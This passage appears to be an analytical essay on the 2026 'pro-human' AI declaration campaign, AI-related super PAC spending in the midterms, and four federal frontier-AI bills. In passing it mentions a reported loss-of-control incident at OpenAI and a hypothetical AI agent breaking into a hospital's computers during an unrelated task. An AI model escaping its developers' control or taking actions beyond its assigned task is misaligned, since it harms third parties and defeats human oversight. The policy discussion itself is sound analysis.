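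On 12 May FLI published *A Better Path*, a series of essays by Aguirre meant to turn the principles into technical, legal and political structures. He would keep AI under human control by changing what companies build. FLI summarizes the essays as a case for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, with liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. A tool that only reads X-rays is easier to control than a general system that can write code and use the internet, because it has fewer ways to act. Liability could push companies toward such tools if it were heaviest for general, highly autonomous systems, as Aguirre had proposed in his earlier essay.

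Access limits and international cooperation go beyond the declaration, which has no clause on who may use a powerful model and never mentions other countries.

The campaign group Ekō promoted the declaration with a public petition. According to the petition page, the drafters had asked Ekō to help make this "the largest public campaign on AI in history" and would deliver the petition to policymakers and company executives around the world. Scripps News ran the headline *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) on 16 September, but it is unclear whether those millions had signed this petition. The form asks for a signer's country but not their state or district, so senators could not use it to find out how many of their constituents had signed. Ekō wrote its appeal for a left-wing audience. The appeal attacks "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman"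 and accuses the industry of making the rich "even more filthy rich", language that the coalition's conservatives might not have chosen.

The Future of Life Institute's largest event was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, which it says drew more than 650 people, about seven times as many as the New Orleans conference. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported beforehand that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon would appear with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. Sanders and Bannon called for stronger AI oversight, and the next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The campaign now had a sitting senator's public support, which the declaration's signatures had not shown.

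Aguirre also co-founded the similarly named but separate Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. It has more than 50 member organizations on four continents, and one of its aims is to coordinate AI policy at the state, federal and international levels.

### Was the movement winning?

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, FLI published "The pro-human movement is winning", a statement by its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, responding to the Senate results. Democrats had won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger over data centers with helping them in key races.

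Most of the AI money came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest industry-backed network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and received $40 million from Anthropic through its nonprofit arm. Two smaller groups tried to defeat candidates they considered too close to the industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) compiled their results.

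| Network | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Lost its three chosen competitive races; won safe seats and Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | Anthropic | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; teachers' unions | All five of its targets lost |
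| Tomorrow Together | Led by a veteran of Harris's 2024 campaign | All six of its targets lost |

In the week FLI released the declaration, three Republicans supported by Leading the Future won primaries in Texas and North Carolina, and the group was planning to spend $125 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Two weeks later, AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, Brown (2026) wrote for the Associated Press.

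The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but the result was hardly a defeat for regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the same act and supports a moratorium on new data centers. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. On the same day as the New York primary, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest in Utah after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill.

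In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency committees using a similar method, giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway and then advertising a high success rate. The losses in competitive seats are therefore more informative than the overall win-loss record. The biggest loss was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham. She lost the Senate race to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

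The industry's loss was not due to having less money than its opponents. Gage counted $27.9 million in direct spending on candidates by the industry's committees and $44.4 million by groups favoring regulation. But Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so the direct spending figures leave out much of what it used. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this violated disclosure rules.

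The Democratic wave is a simpler explanation for most of the results Kleinman could point to. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nearly all the candidates whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Gage gives the two groups a combined record of "11 for 11", which counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave. Of the results listed, only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is not easily explained by the wave.

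Public First's results are a better test of whether voters chose mainly on AI, because the group supported candidates of both parties for the same reason. Most of its Republicans lost while its Democrats won, which suggests that party mattered more than AI. In Florida's 25th District, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

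In an exit poll, 56% of respondents described AI and data centers as having a major or even crucial influence on how they voted, though the subject had barely featured in earlier elections. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

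FLI's advertising doesn't seem to have decided these races either. Industry-backed Republicans lost Senate races in Iowa, Maine and Michigan and a House race in North Carolina, all states where FLI had started its campaign, but they also lost in South Carolina and Montana, where it had not.

Voters expressed their views on AI most clearly in 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of which went against the industry. The declaration has no clause on data centers. People who vote against a data center may be worried about their electricity bills or water supply and may have no opinion on superintelligence.

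So the movement was winning in the sense that candidates had little to fear from supporting AI regulation, and something to fear from the industry's money. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The result was worse for the declaration's cross-party strategy, because most of the Republicans Public First had hoped to send to Congress lost. Supporters of AI laws will need Republican votes, since President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029 and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

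### Four federal proposals beside the principles

Three proposals before Congress in December would regulate frontier AI, and a fourth would ban part of it. Transformer compared the first three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

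| Proposal | Closest principles | Where it falls short of them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent Oversight | No binding federal safety standards | Proposed; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent Oversight | Approval comes before release, not before development | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Independent Oversight; Developer Liability | May slow the growth of capabilities but does not ban superintelligence | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
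| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar) | No Superintelligence Race | Leaves liability and most consumer protections to other laws | Introduced in September; not law |

Trahan's bill is the mildest of the four. A regulator could stop a model it considered dangerous, but companies would have no binding federal standard defining in advance what counts as safe. The declaration's "Independent Safety Standards" clause calls for such a standard. The bill is stricter about state laws, though, than Trahan's earlier work. In June she and the Republican Jay Obernolte had produced a draft called the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions. It was apparently the same House draft that would have suspended state laws on model development for three years.

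The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This goes further than the declaration's clause on chatbots, which requires testing but not approval. For highly autonomous systems, though, the declaration calls for a review before anyone builds them. A check at release comes too late if the danger arises inside the company, for example when it uses an unreleased model for research.

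The SAFE AI draft has the broadest scope. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, the hospital could presumably sue the developer. The declaration's liability clause also covers defects and false claims about what a system can do, which often hurt the customer rather than a third party. The draft would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

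Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to the declaration's most far-reaching clause. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban systems with listed "precursor" traits. Unlike the declaration, the list gives officials something to look for before superintelligence exists, but it has to distinguish the first steps toward superintelligence from ordinary progress. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The declaration has a similar clause against systems that "autonomously self-improve".

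All four proposals focus on the most powerful AI. Their main provisions do not cover personal data, monopolies or chatbots that form attachments with children, although protecting children was one of the most popular ideas in FLI's poll. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The proposals would do little about the uses of AI that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. Their main provisions regulate developers and models. They set no rules for when a person must approve an attack, and they would not stop an agency from buying Americans' location records and analyzing them with AI. The failed 2024 House bill on data purchases would have addressed part of the second problem.

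In September, FLI cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding international agreement on autonomous weapons. They wanted the talks to begin in November at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. An agreement would bind the United States only if it joined, and joining a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

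The three regulatory proposals might give the government a new way to pressure a company like Anthropic. The president appoints the commerce secretary and can dismiss him. An administration angry with a developer over a military contract could find reasons to call the developer's next model dangerous and block it. Courts could review such a decision, but the review could take months, as Anthropic's case in Washington did.

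### Who or what moved Congress

Sanders is the clearest link between the declaration's campaign and a federal bill, since he spoke at the Assembly in the same month that he and Casar introduced their bill. But appearing with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not show that he took the idea from the declaration. FLI had organized a public call for a superintelligence ban in October 2025, and Sanders was active on AI before the Assembly. In March, according to FLI's newsletter, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centers. A bill that borrowed the declaration's wording, or a sponsor who cited it as a reason, would be much better evidence of influence.

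In May, when the White House was considering a group to oversee the testing of powerful models, FLI itself gave the credit to Anthropic's Mythos model. Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, called Mythos "a wakeup call" because it could have caused havoc on the internet and only the company's own decision had kept it from wide release. He also noted that Trump had voiced some support for a "kill switch" once AI's hacking abilities seemed to threaten the financial system. An off-switch is one of the declaration's principles, but by FLI's account Trump came to the idea through Mythos.

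In its August newsletter, the Future of Life Institute reported on a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request by more than 1,000 AI company employees for an option to slow development. The November issue covered what the institute called a cybersecurity "black October". These events would have put pressure on Congress even without the declaration.

AI executives were asking for rules too. In June OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), asking for a national framework based on the state frontier laws and a stronger role for CAISI, the government's AI testing center in the Commerce Department. All three regulatory proposals would put their new regulator in the same department. Altman met congressional leaders the week the blueprint was published.

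Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. The SAFE AI draft also includes evaluators inside companies and treats the speed of progress as a concern. On these points the draft is much closer to Amodei's plan than to any of the 33 principles, though the similarity doesn't show who influenced whom.

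This is awkward for the coalition because FLI had kept the big AI companies out of the drafting, and the declaration's "No Regulatory Capture" clause would deny them "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That charge is too simple, because a power to block training would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals. But Anthropic's $40 million was one of the largest contributions to the election campaign for stronger AI rules. The coalition's own members had a smaller part in that campaign. The American Federation of Teachers, whose president helped draft the declaration, was among the backers of Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI industry money "politically toxic".
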